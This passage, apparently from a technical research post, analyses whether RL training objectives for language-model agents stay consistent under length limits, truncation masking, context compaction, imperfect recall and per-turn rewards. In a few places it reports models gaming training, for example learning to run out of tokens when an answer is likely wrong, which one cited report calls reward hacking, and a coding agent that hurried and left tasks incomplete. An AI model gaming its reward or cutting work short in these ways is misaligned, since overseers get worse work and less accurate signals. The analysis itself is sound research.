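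The problem disappears when γ = 1. Ayoub and colleagues' recipe also avoids it with γ below 1, because the discount on the whole response's reward already starts at the prompt. GiGPO's step advantage discounts from the current turn and has no outer discount factor. With one constant discount, omitting that factor doesn't change which continuation is best at a given prefix, but it changes how much weight each prefix gets when updates for different prefixes conflict in shared parameters.

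### When a length limit is part of the state

Reinforcement learning researchers studied time limits long before they trained language models to reason. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that if a task really ends at a fixed time, the time left is part of the state. In one example, an agent can wait, with a reward of 0, or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 at once and then −1 at every later step. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left can't carry out this plan, and with ten steps it does best never to jump. Giving PPO the time remaining as an input significantly improved its performance and stability on simulated robot tasks. One simulated robot learned to leap forward just before the end to gain extra distance.

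That final leap is consistent with the robot's original plan. Similarly, a language model that starts wrapping up its reasoning near a known limit may be following the plan that was best from the prompt. The prefix shows how many tokens the model has used and, if the limit is fixed, how many are left. A restarted run must keep the remaining budget. With 100 tokens left, it may be best to answer immediately, but with a fresh budget of 1,000, it may be best to keep thinking.

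A hidden length limit is a form of ordinary uncertainty. Suppose the limit is equally likely to be 1,000 or 4,000 tokens. At the prompt, an answer completed within 1,000 tokens has a weight of 1, and one completed between 1,000 and 4,000 has a weight of 0.5. If the model is still running after 1,000 tokens, the limit must be 4,000, so the remaining weights all double. Because they change by the same factor, they satisfy Lattimore and Hutter's condition. The restart would fail only if it drew a new limit and ignored that the model had already passed 1,000 tokens.

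Changing the limit between training stages changes the objective. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared two training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with a limit of 16,000 tokens throughout and one that switched from 8,000 to 16,000 after 540 steps. Both reached about 60% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, but the staged run took about 100 fewer hours over 1,000 steps. Its responses became longer soon after the switch because the model was adapting to the new limit. Each stage's objective was consistent on its own, but continuing an unfinished first-stage response in the second stage would mix the two objectives.

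The same applies when developers deploy or test a model with a different limit. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) found that a 4,352-token cap cut off 1.3% to 10.3% of responses from GRPO-trained models on its main test, depending on the run. On problems unlike the training set, the cap cut off 20% to 55% of responses, so the paper draws no conclusions from those scores.

### Masking truncated responses

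The simplest way to treat a response that reaches the limit without an answer is to score it as wrong. The score is then a fixed function of the transcript and the limit, so the objective stays consistent. *DAPO* argues that this can punish sound reasoning merely for being long, and offers two alternatives. Soft overlong punishment subtracts a penalty that grows as the response approaches the limit. This penalty is also a function of the transcript. Overlong filtering masks truncated responses so they contribute nothing to the loss.

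Masking a response affects the update the same way as giving it an advantage of zero, as if its reward equaled the group's average. Suppose the model reaches a prefix where it has a 0.3 chance of answering correctly, in a group whose average reward is 0.6. The calculations in the table leave out the standard deviation.

| Treatment of truncated responses | Advantage of answering | Advantage of running out of tokens |
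|---|---|---|
| Score as wrong | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Mask | −0.3 | 0 |
| Score by the estimated chance of success | −0.3 | −0.3 |

With masking, the model does better by running out of tokens than by answering. Whether running out is better depends on the group's average reward, so masking also fails the restart test. Suppose that from this prefix, a careful answer succeeds 35% of the time and a hasty one 25%. In the original group, running out of tokens is better than either answer. In a restarted group with equal numbers of careful and hasty answers, the average is 0.3, so a careful answer has an advantage of +0.05 and is better than running out.

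A short derivation shows what masking optimises. Let q be the chance that a response finishes within the limit and a the accuracy of the finished responses. Scoring truncated responses as wrong maximises overall accuracy, q · a. If the baseline is the mean of the finished responses only, the average update is

∇(qa) − a∇q = q∇a.

Leaving truncated responses out of the loss raises accuracy among finished responses but puts no direct pressure on the model to finish. The model can raise this accuracy by running out of tokens when its answer is likely to be wrong. If truncated responses still count as zeros in the group's mean, the baseline is lower, so running out is better than answering at fewer prefixes. For example, if 40% of responses are truncated and accuracy among the rest is 0.6, the baseline falls from 0.6 to 0.36.

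The third treatment in the table follows a proposal by Pardo and colleagues for tasks where the limit exists only to make training practical. A critic estimates how much reward would have followed the cutoff, and the algorithm uses this estimate in place of the missing outcome. In their experiments, an agent trained on 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. GRPO has no critic, and masking effectively substitutes the group's average for the estimate.

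### Experiments on masking

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* provides the clearest confirmation. At the start of one training run with an 8,000-token limit, about 40% of responses were truncated. The paper compared both versions of masking against scoring these responses as wrong. When truncated responses were left out of the group's mean, accuracy among finished responses rose, but the truncation rate also rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell. The authors call this a form of reward hacking. Keeping truncated responses in the mean gave results between those of the other two methods.

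At a limit of 32,000 tokens, where truncation was rare, all three models had the same accuracy on AIME 2024. Scoring truncated responses as wrong made responses shorter, but later training stages could still lengthen them, so the final recipe did not mask truncated responses. These experiments did not support the worry that penalties would permanently discourage long reasoning.

*VL Norm* (2025) found that overlong filtering produced the longest responses of the methods it compared on an arithmetic puzzle, probably because responses that ran over the limit were not penalized. Soft overlong punishment produced the shortest responses, and neither method improved performance.

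Other results are less favourable to the prediction. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with several length limits. With a 20,000-token limit, filtering lengthened responses and had little benefit, but with an 8,000-token limit it shortened them and clearly improved accuracy. Filtering also reduced the share of truncated responses that repeated themselves without stopping, which is the opposite of learning to run out of tokens on purpose. The paper suggests that a strict limit encourages concise answers, but filtering itself does not. The incentive to run out of tokens is real, but other parts of training can outweigh it, and a model can learn from long failures only if it produces them often enough.

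The same incentive can arise without a length limit. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* describes GFPO, a method that keeps only some of the responses in each group, such as the shortest, and gives the rest zero advantage. A wrong answer long enough to be excluded therefore receives zero advantage instead of the negative advantage that a short wrong answer receives.

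### A limit the model misjudged

In September 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, described a related problem in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*. Anthropic's model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left in its context window (the amount of text it can process at once). As it approached what it took to be the end of the window, it began to summarise its progress and hurry to finish, sometimes taking shortcuts or leaving tasks incomplete even though it had plenty of room. Cognition reduced the problem by enabling a window of one million tokens but using only 200,000 of them.

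A wrong estimate of the remaining tokens is enough to explain this behaviour, even though it looks like a change of plan. Suppose a thorough repair needs 20,000 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time, while a quick one needs 5,000 and succeeds 60% of the time. The best plan from the start is to make the thorough repair if at least 20,000 tokens remain and the quick one otherwise. A model that has 50,000 tokens left but estimates that it has 10,000 will choose the quick repair. It is still following the original plan, but the error lowers its chance of success from 90% to 60%.

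Correcting the model's belief about its limit can help tell the two explanations apart. A model that has only misjudged the limit will return to the thorough repair once it knows how much room it has. An agent whose preferences have reversed, like the one that bought a gym membership and then went home, already has the facts right and would still depart from its earlier plan. Cognition's workaround fits a false belief, since changing the apparent limit changed the behaviour. But its account is informal and includes no controlled comparison, so the model may also have learned to hurry late in long tasks. Developers can also avoid the limit by replacing the history with a summary, but then the model may lose information its plan depended on.

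## Checking what the agent forgets

The proof that the best plan stays best assumed the model can tell any two prefixes apart. Many long-running agents can't, because their transcripts outgrow the context window and the software around the model then removes part of the history.

### How agents shorten their history

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, classify the methods by what happens to the old turns. The common ones are:

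- A sliding window keeps the most recent turns and drops the rest.
- Deletion removes particular items, such as long tool results.
- An edited memory is a set of notes that the model rewrites as it works.
- Context compaction replaces a long history with a summary that the model writes.
- Folding removes the intermediate steps of a finished sub-task and keeps only its result.

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) uses a typical form of compaction. When fewer than 10,240 tokens of the context window remain, the model writes a summary, then continues from the system prompt, the summary and the last two turns. This happens at most three times per episode, so an episode can be up to four times as long as the window.

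In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) let the agent decide when to shorten its history. The agent opens a branch for a sub-task such as a long search, works there, and returns to the main thread with a short message. The rest of the branch then disappears from the context.

Lack of space is not the only reason to forget. *Imperfect-Recall Games* notes that developers may want an agent to forget sensitive data.

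### Forgetting a fact and forgetting one's place

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) groups the histories that a decision-maker can't tell apart. For a language model, these are the histories that leave identical text in its window. The agent has perfect recall if all histories in each group contain the same sequence of earlier windows and actions. Otherwise it has imperfect recall.

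*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of imperfect recall. A forgetful agent has forgotten an observation or the outcome of an earlier decision. An absent-minded agent doesn't know whether it has already made the decision it faces, so two points in the same episode look identical to it.

Forgetting a fact is enough to break time consistency. Suppose an agent sees at the start whether a bug is in the parser or the database, each with probability 0.5. It can apply a workaround, which passes the tests half the time, or investigate. Investigating fills the context window, so the agent forgets where the bug is and must then choose a repair without knowing. The parser repair works on 80% of parser bugs, the database repair works on 90% of database bugs, and neither works on the other kind.

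The best plan is to use the workaround for parser bugs, investigate database bugs, and always choose the database repair after investigating. It succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. If training restarts just after the agent has seen a parser bug, every episode has a parser bug. The best continuation is then to investigate and choose the parser repair, which succeeds 80% of the time instead of 50%. The original plan can't include this continuation for parser bugs alone, because the agent would have to choose the parser repair for database bugs too, so the proof's edit at a single prefix is no longer possible.

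### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example involves the other kind of forgetting. A driver leaves a bar at night and must take the second exit to get home. Taking the first exit scores 0, taking the second scores 4, and missing both scores 1. The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether one has already gone by.

Let p be the probability of continuing at an exit, which has to be the same at both. The expected score, judged at the bar, is

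U(p) = (1 − p) · 0 + p(1 − p) · 4 + p² · 1 = 4p − 3p².

The slope is 4 − 6p, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected score of 4/3. Always continuing scores 1 and always exiting scores 0. Randomising is strictly better than either, and Piccione and Rubinstein show that this can happen only with absent-mindedness.

Now suppose the driver follows this plan, reaches an exit and reconsiders.

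1. Every trip passes the first exit and two thirds of trips reach the second. Of all the exits the driver meets, a share of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 are therefore first exits.
2. If the driver continues with a new probability q from now on, the expected score is 4q − 3q² at the first exit and 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q at the second. The average is 0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q).
3. This is highest at q = 1/3, where it is 1.8. Keeping to 2/3 gives 1.6.

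The driver wants to change the plan, although nothing unexpected has happened and the payoffs are the same. Judged at the bar, the new plan scores only 1. It isn't stable, because a driver who continues less often should believe more strongly that this is the first exit. Repeated revision settles on continuing with probability 4/9, which scores 1.19 from the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein find more generally that, under imperfect recall, the best plan may be inconsistent and requiring consistency may lead to a worse one.

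### Why 2/3 can still be stable

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations but are consistent. In this approach, as Fox and colleagues describe it, the driver controls only the present action, while the choice at the other exit stays at 2/3.

If the driver continues now, the expected score is 4/3 + 2/3 = 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second. The average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. If the driver exits now, the average is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The two actions are equally good, so the driver has no reason to change the probability of continuing from 2/3. At any other probability, one action would be better.

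The earlier calculation gave 1/3 because it counted the second exit twice. Multiplying its average by 5/3, the average number of exits reached per trip, gives U(q) + (2/3)(4 − 3q). The first term already includes the expected payoff from the second exit onward, and the second term adds it again.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a second way to reach 2/3. The driver can treat the new choice as applying at both exits, provided the driver forms beliefs by counting trips instead of exits. Every trip reaches an exit, so the driver is then maximising U(q) again. The paper also proves that the best plan is always stable under both approaches.

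Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, objects to the model, arguing that a well-formulated problem never puts two decisions from the same path in one group. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, accepts such groups and lets them overlap. He constructs a case in which the best plan is no longer stable when the player acts.

### An agent whose window looks the same twice

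Suppose an agent must run a script exactly once to raise every price in a shop's database. Its context window holds only the task and the latest tool reply, which reads "ready" both before and after the first run. The agent scores 0 if it finishes without running the script and 4 if it finishes after one run. A second run ends the episode with a score of 1. Running the script corresponds to driving on, and finishing to taking the exit, so the best plan is to run the script with probability 2/3 each time the agent sees "ready".

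This recipe fails the restart test. If training restarted from the state just after the first run, the agent would learn to finish every time, but the plan has it finish only a third of the time. The reply by Aumann and colleagues makes a narrower point, that an agent that doesn't know where it is wouldn't gain by changing one choice.

Ordinary policy-gradient training selects the planning answer. Without a baseline, the update multiplies each rollout's score by the sum of the log-probability gradients for all its decisions.

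| Rollout | Probability | Score | Sum of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 1 − p | 0 | −1/(1 − p) |
| Run, finish | p(1 − p) | 4 | 1/p − 1/(1 − p) |
| Run, run | p² | 1 | 2/p |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives the slope of U, 4(1 − 2p) + 2p = 4 − 6p. Training therefore stops at p = 2/3, where the slope is zero. The algorithm does not need a belief about where the agent is, because complete rollouts contain each decision exactly as often as it occurs.

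Tewolde and colleagues prove that, in general, the derivative of the planning score with respect to an action's probability equals the expected number of times the agent faces the decision, multiplied by the value of taking that action once and leaving everything else unchanged. For example, at p = 1/2 the agent faces the decision 1.5 times on average. Running the script once is worth 2 and finishing is worth 4/3. The difference times 1.5 is 1, which matches the derivative 4 − 6p.

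A developer who then uses greedy decoding loses the benefit of this training. The trained agent runs the script with probability above one half, so under greedy decoding it runs the script both times and scores 1.

### When training cuts the episode into segments

Compaction divides an episode into segments, each with its own context. Training code often stores them as separate samples, and the result depends on how the code scores and weights them. The table treats each decision in the script example as one segment. The last two rows subtract the mean score of all rollouts as a baseline.

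| Treatment of segments | Probability of running the script | Score from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Final score for every segment, equal weight for every decision | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Only the reward earned inside each segment | 0 | 0 |
| Saved windows as new prompts, collected once at p = 2/3 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Saved windows as new prompts, collected again after each update | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| Rollout's weight multiplied by its number of segments | 0.56 | 1.30 |
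| Rollout's weight divided by its number of segments | 0.87 | 1.21 |

If each segment counts only its own reward, the first run of the script earns nothing, because its benefit comes in the next segment. After that run, finishing is better than running it again. Training therefore pushes the shared probability towards finishing until the agent never runs the script.

If a developer saves each window as a prompt, along with the state of the database, 60% of the new prompts come from before the first run and 40% from after it. Training from these prompts maximises the same average that the driver mistakenly maximised to get 1/3. Complete rollouts from the original prompt already include the second decision, so the extra prompts cause it to be counted twice.

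The last two rows change the objective from the average score to the average of the weight times the difference between the score and the baseline. Multiplying by the number of segments strengthens the penalty for running the script twice relative to the penalty for never running it, and dividing does the opposite. GRPO's division by response length causes the same kind of distortion.

Li and colleagues warn that averaging the loss within each segment gives more weight to rollouts with more compactions. They instead give every token in the batch equal weight. An unbiased update also contains more terms for longer rollouts, so the larger total is not the whole problem. Averaging also weights individual tokens incorrectly, giving a token in a 500-token summary 40 times the weight of a token in a 20,000-token stretch of work with the same advantage.

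### A summary pays off through its reader

Writing a summary is an action that earns no reward by itself. Its value is the expected final score of a later agent that has only the summary and a few recent turns. Li and colleagues measured how much the score depends on the summaries by keeping the same model for the task and changing the model that wrote them. On a sample of software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 50.5% with its own summaries, 55.5% with those of Qwen3.5-27B and 49.0% with those of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

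In the bug example, a one-word summary, "parser" or "database," removes the inconsistency. The agent can investigate both kinds of bug and choose the right repair, so it succeeds 85% of the time. If restarted after a parser bug, it would choose the same continuation.

Training may not find this plan, because the writer and the reader have to change together. Suppose the reader always chooses the database repair, whatever the summary contains. Investigating a parser bug and reporting it accurately then scores 0, while the workaround scores 0.5. The reader never receives a summary about a parser bug, so it cannot learn the right response, and the agent can stay at 70%. Tewolde and colleagues give a game with the same difficulty, where a player scores 0 and no single change helps, although randomising between two other actions would score 1.25. Finding the best plan is also NP-hard in general,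 so no efficient method is likely to avoid getting stuck in every such case.

Language models don't normally start training in such an extreme position, because they already write informative summaries and respond to them. The difficulty is more likely to affect details the model hasn't yet learned to use.

### Giving summaries credit

Recent methods differ mainly in what they add to or subtract from the final reward. For example, *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a reward for summaries that preserve the behaviour the full history would have produced. The table shows each method's success rate beside that of its closest comparison. The models and training data differ between methods, so success rates are comparable only within a row. BrowseComp-Plus consists of difficult research questions, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 of command-line tasks.

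| Method | Test | Comparison | Comparison result | Method's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompactionRL | SWE-bench Verified, 200 tasks | No training on summary tokens | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| CompactionRL | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | No training on summary tokens | 21.7% | 26.2% |
| RECAP | BrowseComp-Plus | GRPO with the same compaction | 58.2% | 62.8% |
| RECAP | SWE-bench Verified | GRPO with the same compaction | 46.8% | 51.1% |
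| ECHO | BrowseComp-Plus | GRPO with rolling summaries | 36.1% | 43.4% |
| Context folding | BrowseComp-Plus | GRPO without folding penalties | 56.7% | 62.0% |
| Context folding | SWE-bench Verified | GRPO without folding penalties | 56.4% | 58.0% |

CompactionRL stays closest to the planning objective. It uses PPO and assigns the final task reward to every segment, including the summaries, with no separate reward for a good summary. The figures above are for GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model. During training, the summaries became longer and more detailed when the loss included their tokens, but shorter when Li and colleagues left those tokens out. Averaging the loss within segments reduced the SWE-bench result from 66.4% to 60.0%, almost the same as before training.

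Training a model without compaction may not prepare it to work with compaction. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the SWE-bench result of the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash from 47.3% to 52.5% when both training and testing used a single window. When testing used compaction, the same training lowered the result from 50.5% to 48.2%.

CompactionRL also shrinks the advantages in earlier segments according to how many tokens the model generated afterwards. Li and colleagues do this to stop the final reward from appearing too close to early actions, and they describe it as an approximation that keeps training efficient. But their discount factor is 1, so with an accurate critic, the advantages would be right on average without this correction. The correction also penalizes earlier segments less for a failure that takes many more tokens than for a quick one. Still, removing it lowered the SWE-bench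 result to 63.0%.

RECAP compares the model's token probabilities after a compaction with those it would have had with the full history. The summary's extra reward is minus the total KL divergence between these two sets of probabilities, up to the next compaction. Each later token also gets a correction towards what the model would have chosen with the full history. Like GRPO's loss penalty, this correction ignores the divergence that a token causes later.

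Imitating the full-history model is also a different goal from planning well with limited memory. In the script example, suppose the model would make the right choice 99% of the time at each step if it could see the full history. Training with only RECAP's correction for actions would converge to running the script with probability 0.70, which is close to the best plan only by coincidence. If running the script twice scored 0 instead of 1, the best probability would be 0.5, but imitation would still give 0.70. Its average score would then be 0.85, compared with 1 for the best plan. RECAP limits this problem by combining imitation with the task reward.

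Jiang and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with a 32,000-token window. Without the correction for later actions, the extra reward for summaries lowered the result on BrowseComp-Plus to 56.7% but raised it on SWE-bench to 47.9%. The gain from the full method is clearer on SWE-bench, because the BrowseComp-Plus results varied more between the four evaluation runs, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 3.9 points. GRPO with a 128,000-token window and no compaction reached 63.8% on BrowseComp-Plus and 55.5% on SWE-bench, so compaction still lowered the result on SWE-bench.

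ECHO stores a short finding for every turn, and the model chooses which findings to carry forward. In a successful rollout, credit goes to the final segment, the turns selected for its context, the findings from those turns and the selections themselves. Other tokens get no credit, and neither do failed rollouts. For a single prompt, an update that ignored failures would still raise the success rate if every token in a success had equal weight. Crediting earlier turns only when they are selected later can instead make training favour a worse action. Suppose one search leads to success 60% of the time, but the model later selects it in only half of those successes. Another leads to success 50% of the time, and the model always selects it. Their average credits are in the ratio 0.3 to 0.5, so training favours the worse search. If the same choice comes in the final segment, it gets credit in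 every success, and training favours the better search. A restart that puts the choice in the final segment can therefore reverse the preference.

Even so, ECHO performed well. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it needed 45.3 turns per task at the end of training, compared with 62.5 for rolling summaries. Spreading credit over all tokens instead reduced its average score on other benchmarks from 40.2% to 35.6%. When episodes are this long, reducing noise may matter more than keeping the update unbiased.

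Context folding gives the returned message the final reward but adds penalties to particular tokens. For example, if the main thread fills more than half the window, its tokens get a penalty of 1, except in turns that open a branch. Each token's total can't go below 0, so the penalty makes a success count as a failure for those tokens and doesn't change the score of a failure. Some tokens in an episode are therefore rewarded for success alone, and others for success with a short main thread. Sun and colleagues found that the penalties helped a 36-billion-parameter model. With a 32,000-token window, the model also outperformed GRPO with a window ten times as large (54.0% on BrowseComp-Plus and 57.4% on SWE-bench).

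These success rates don't show whether compaction made an agent abandon its plan. A higher success rate could come from more informative summaries, better use of them or better work before the first compaction. A change of behaviour after a compaction wouldn't show that the agent abandoned its plan either, because the best plan for a forgetful agent already accounts for its forgetting. In the bug example, an agent that always chooses the database repair is following its plan, even though it would choose differently with its full history.

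### When compaction does no harm

Compaction preserves consistency when the summary keeps everything relevant to the remaining reward. If two histories lead to the same window, every possible continuation must have the same expected final score after both, apart from a difference that is the same for every continuation, such as points already earned. Changing the continuation at that window then gains the same amount g after each of those histories, so the total gain is g times the chance of reaching the window. The original proof then works with windows in place of prefixes.

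Identical windows at two points of an episode are harmless under the same condition. The script example violates that condition because finishing scores 0 before the script's first run and 4 after it. Adding "the script has run" to the window raises the best score from 1.33 to 4.

Once a summary records the result of a search, it can usually omit the details. It needs to keep the user's instructions, actions with lasting effects, failed attempts that the agent might otherwise repeat, and how many tokens or turns remain. It must also keep the information needed for every possible continuation, including ones the current model would never choose. A summary that leaves the model's current behaviour unchanged can therefore still omit a fact that a better plan would need.

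## Checking multi-turn episodes

A developer can make the objective of a multi-turn episode inconsistent through the way they reward single turns, combine several attempts or decide where the episode ends. Splitting an episode into turns doesn't cause inconsistency, and neither do random replies from tools or users, because the proof in the section on the decision process allows for both.

### Rewards for individual turns

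A developer can reward good intermediate steps, such as a useful search, as well as the final answer. If each turn's return is the sum of all rewards from that turn to the end, the objective stays consistent, because the total is a fixed function of the transcript.

Scoring each reply only for its own quality is different. Suppose a user makes a vague request, and the assistant can either ask what the user meant or guess.

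| First reply | Rating of first reply | Rating of final answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Guess | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The whole conversation goes better if the assistant asks a question, but an update that counts only the first reply's rating favours guessing. Such an update also fails the restart test. At the first turn, the final answer has no weight, so a plan to guess and then answer carelessly ties for best. But at the second turn, only the final answer counts, so answering carelessly is worse than answering carefully.

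Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PPO to answer questions by searching Wikipedia in up to four turns. They compared a reward for the final answer alone, a merged reward that adds points for earlier turns but is given only at the end of the episode, and rewards from a language-model judge given at the end of each turn. They also tried splitting each episode into single-turn training examples. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over seven datasets.

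| Training | Final answer only | Merged | Per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole episodes | 0.432 | 0.419 | 0.447 |
| Each turn separately | 0.335 | 0.280 | 0.293 |

(For whole episodes with merged rewards, the paper copies its scores from earlier work and gives their average as 0.429, but the seven scores average 0.419.)

When rewards are summed over a whole episode, giving the same points earlier or later doesn't change the total, so the best policy stays the same and only the noise in the updates differs. Adding points for searches changes the objective, because a model may then give up a little accuracy for better-rated searches. In this experiment, accuracy rose slightly instead, and training was more stable.

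Separate training did much worse. Wei and colleagues report that it often produced high ratings for single turns but poor final answers, as expected from the example. But scores also fell by about 0.10 when the reward for the separate examples was based on the final answer, so single-turn ratings can't be the whole explanation.

They also adapted GRPO to per-turn rewards. At every turn, the method samples several replies from the same state and compares their immediate rewards. A turn's advantage is its own result in this comparison plus the discounted results of later turns and of the final answer. Advantages measured against other replies from the same state average to zero in that state, so a turn gets credit for its own reward and the final answer, but not for the rewards it makes possible in between. Suppose one first reply leads to a state where every second reply earns 1, and another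 leads to a state where every second reply earns 0. Within each state, all the second replies earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the first turn gets no credit for reaching the better state.

The method also divides each set of rewards by its own standard deviation. If half the searches earn 0.1 and half earn 0.2, that difference counts as much as the one between right and wrong answers in an evenly split group.

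Wei and colleagues tested this method only with two turns, where there are no rewards in between to miss. The method reached an exact-match score of 0.501, compared with 0.335 for GRPO with the merged reward. GRPO with only the final-answer reward scored 0 and stopped using the search tool successfully. The final-answer objective was consistent, but training failed to optimise it. The method would also need a lot of compute for long episodes, because the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of turns.

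### Treating a whole turn as one action

*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) changes the update instead of the reward. Its critic makes one prediction at the start of each turn, after the latest tool reply, rather than one at every token as in ordinary PPO, and all tokens in the response share the same advantage. Li and colleagues argue that token-level predictions are hard to learn because most steps add one token to the context, while a tool reply adds a whole block at once.

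The return is the same whether the action is a token or a turn (see the section on the decision process), so changing the action from one to the other can't make a consistent objective inconsistent. The table shows average rewards on WebShop and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a wrong push may be impossible to undo.

| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
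| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Li and colleagues attribute GRPO's crashes to noisy advantages and to giving every turn the same advantage. Equal credit is correct on average, as shown earlier, so it can do harm only by adding noise. Removing the KL penalty or the division by the standard deviation didn't prevent the crashes, and using more varied prompts only delayed them.

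How much a critic helps depends on the setup. In the *T2PO* experiments of Wang and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model succeeded on 68.6% of WebShop tasks when trained with GRPO and 61.9% when trained with PPO.

Turn-PPO worked best with a discount factor of 0.99 per turn. Li and colleagues say that token-level PPO needs a factor of exactly 1, because with even a slightly lower factor, almost none of the final reward would reach the early tokens of a long episode.

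### Comparing actions from a shared state

GiGPO's step-level advantage (see the section on discounts) compares actions taken from the same state, such as a page of search results, without extra sampling. Its baseline is the average return from that state rather than from the prompt.

If we leave out the discount and the standard deviation, adding GiGPO's step-level advantage to the episode-level advantage changes only how much each state counts. Subtracting the mean of n returns multiplies the average update by (n − 1)/n. In a group of eight episodes, the episode-level advantage gives every action's effect on success a weight of 7/8. With GiGPO's default settings, the step-level advantage adds (n − 1)/n for a state that occurs n times. The total weight is 0.875 for a state that occurs once, 1.375 for one that occurs twice and 1.75 for one that all eight episodes visit once.

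A decision that comes up in every episode thus counts twice as much as one that comes up in a single episode. The best action in each state stays the same, so the method passes the restart test if the model can learn the best action everywhere. If shared parameters prevent this, the weighting affects which states the model gets right. The calculation assumes that the visits come from different episodes. When an agent revisits a page within one episode, its first action there helps determine which returns enter the baseline, so the baseline is no longer neutral.

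Repeated states are common early in training because untrained agents go in circles. In the ALFWorld runs of Feng and colleagues, fewer than 35% of groups contained only one visit at every stage of training. By the end, most groups had six to eight visits because all eight episodes followed similar routes.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the weights again. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate on ALFWorld was 86.7% with the division and 86.1% without it. On WebShop, it was 65.0% with the division and 67.4% without it. These weights therefore seem to matter little for that model on these two benchmarks. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a state gets no step-level signal if all its returns are equal. *AdaStep* (2026) weights each state according to how much of the variation in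 returns comes from the choice of action.

Two visits to the same page can follow different histories. In *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, He, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared GiGPO's advantages with ones computed only from visits that also shared the recent history in the model's context. GiGPO's advantages differed noticeably from these, and GRPO's episode-level advantages differed even more. They describe this as a bias that can seriously harm training.

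The problem is smaller than it sounds for the average update. Suppose two histories are equally common and the agent chooses at random between buying and searching again.

| History and action | Chance of success | Advantage, shared baseline | Advantage, own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First history, buy | 0.9 | +0.325 | +0.05 |
| First history, search | 0.8 | +0.225 | −0.05 |
| Second history, buy | 0.2 | −0.375 | −0.10 |
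| Second history, search | 0.4 | −0.175 | +0.10 |

The shared baseline makes both actions look good after the first history and bad after the second. But with either baseline, buying is ahead by 0.1 after the first history and searching is ahead by 0.2 after the second, and only these gaps affect the average update. The errors in single advantages still make the updates noisier. He et al. reduce these errors by averaging over groups that share different amounts of the history, giving more weight to those that share more, and report better results than GiGPO on both benchmarks.

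This argument requires the model's context to show which history occurred. If the part that distinguishes the two histories has dropped out of the context, the model has to choose the same action after both, and the problem becomes one of forgetting.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Developers often sample several answers and keep the best one. Max@k, the expected highest reward among k independent attempts, measures how well this works. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how max@k differs from average reward with two policies. One has an average reward of 6 and a max@2 of 6, while the other has an average of 5 and a max@2 of 7.5.

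When rewards are only 0 or 1, max@k is the same as pass@k, which rises with the success rate and so passes the restart test for independent attempts. With graded rewards, max@k can fail the test. Suppose an episode ends with a reward of 0.6 half the time. In the other half, the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise.

Judged from the prompt, max@2 works out as follows:

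1. If the agent always takes the sure option, at least one of two attempts earns 0.6 with probability 0.75, and otherwise both earn 0.5. The expected maximum is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.575.
2. If it always gambles, one attempt earns 1 with probability 0.125. At least one of two does so with probability 1 − 0.875² ≈ 0.234.
3. Both gambling attempts earn 0 with probability 0.375² ≈ 0.141. In the remaining 62.5% of cases the best reward is 0.6, so the expected maximum is 0.234 + 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.609.

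The plan made at the prompt is therefore to gamble. If the run is restarted at the choice, the sure option is better, because two attempts at it give 0.5, while two gambles give 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375.

A policy can also mix the two options, which gives a still higher score.

| Behaviour at the choice | Max@2 from the prompt | Max@2 after a restart there |
|---|---|---|
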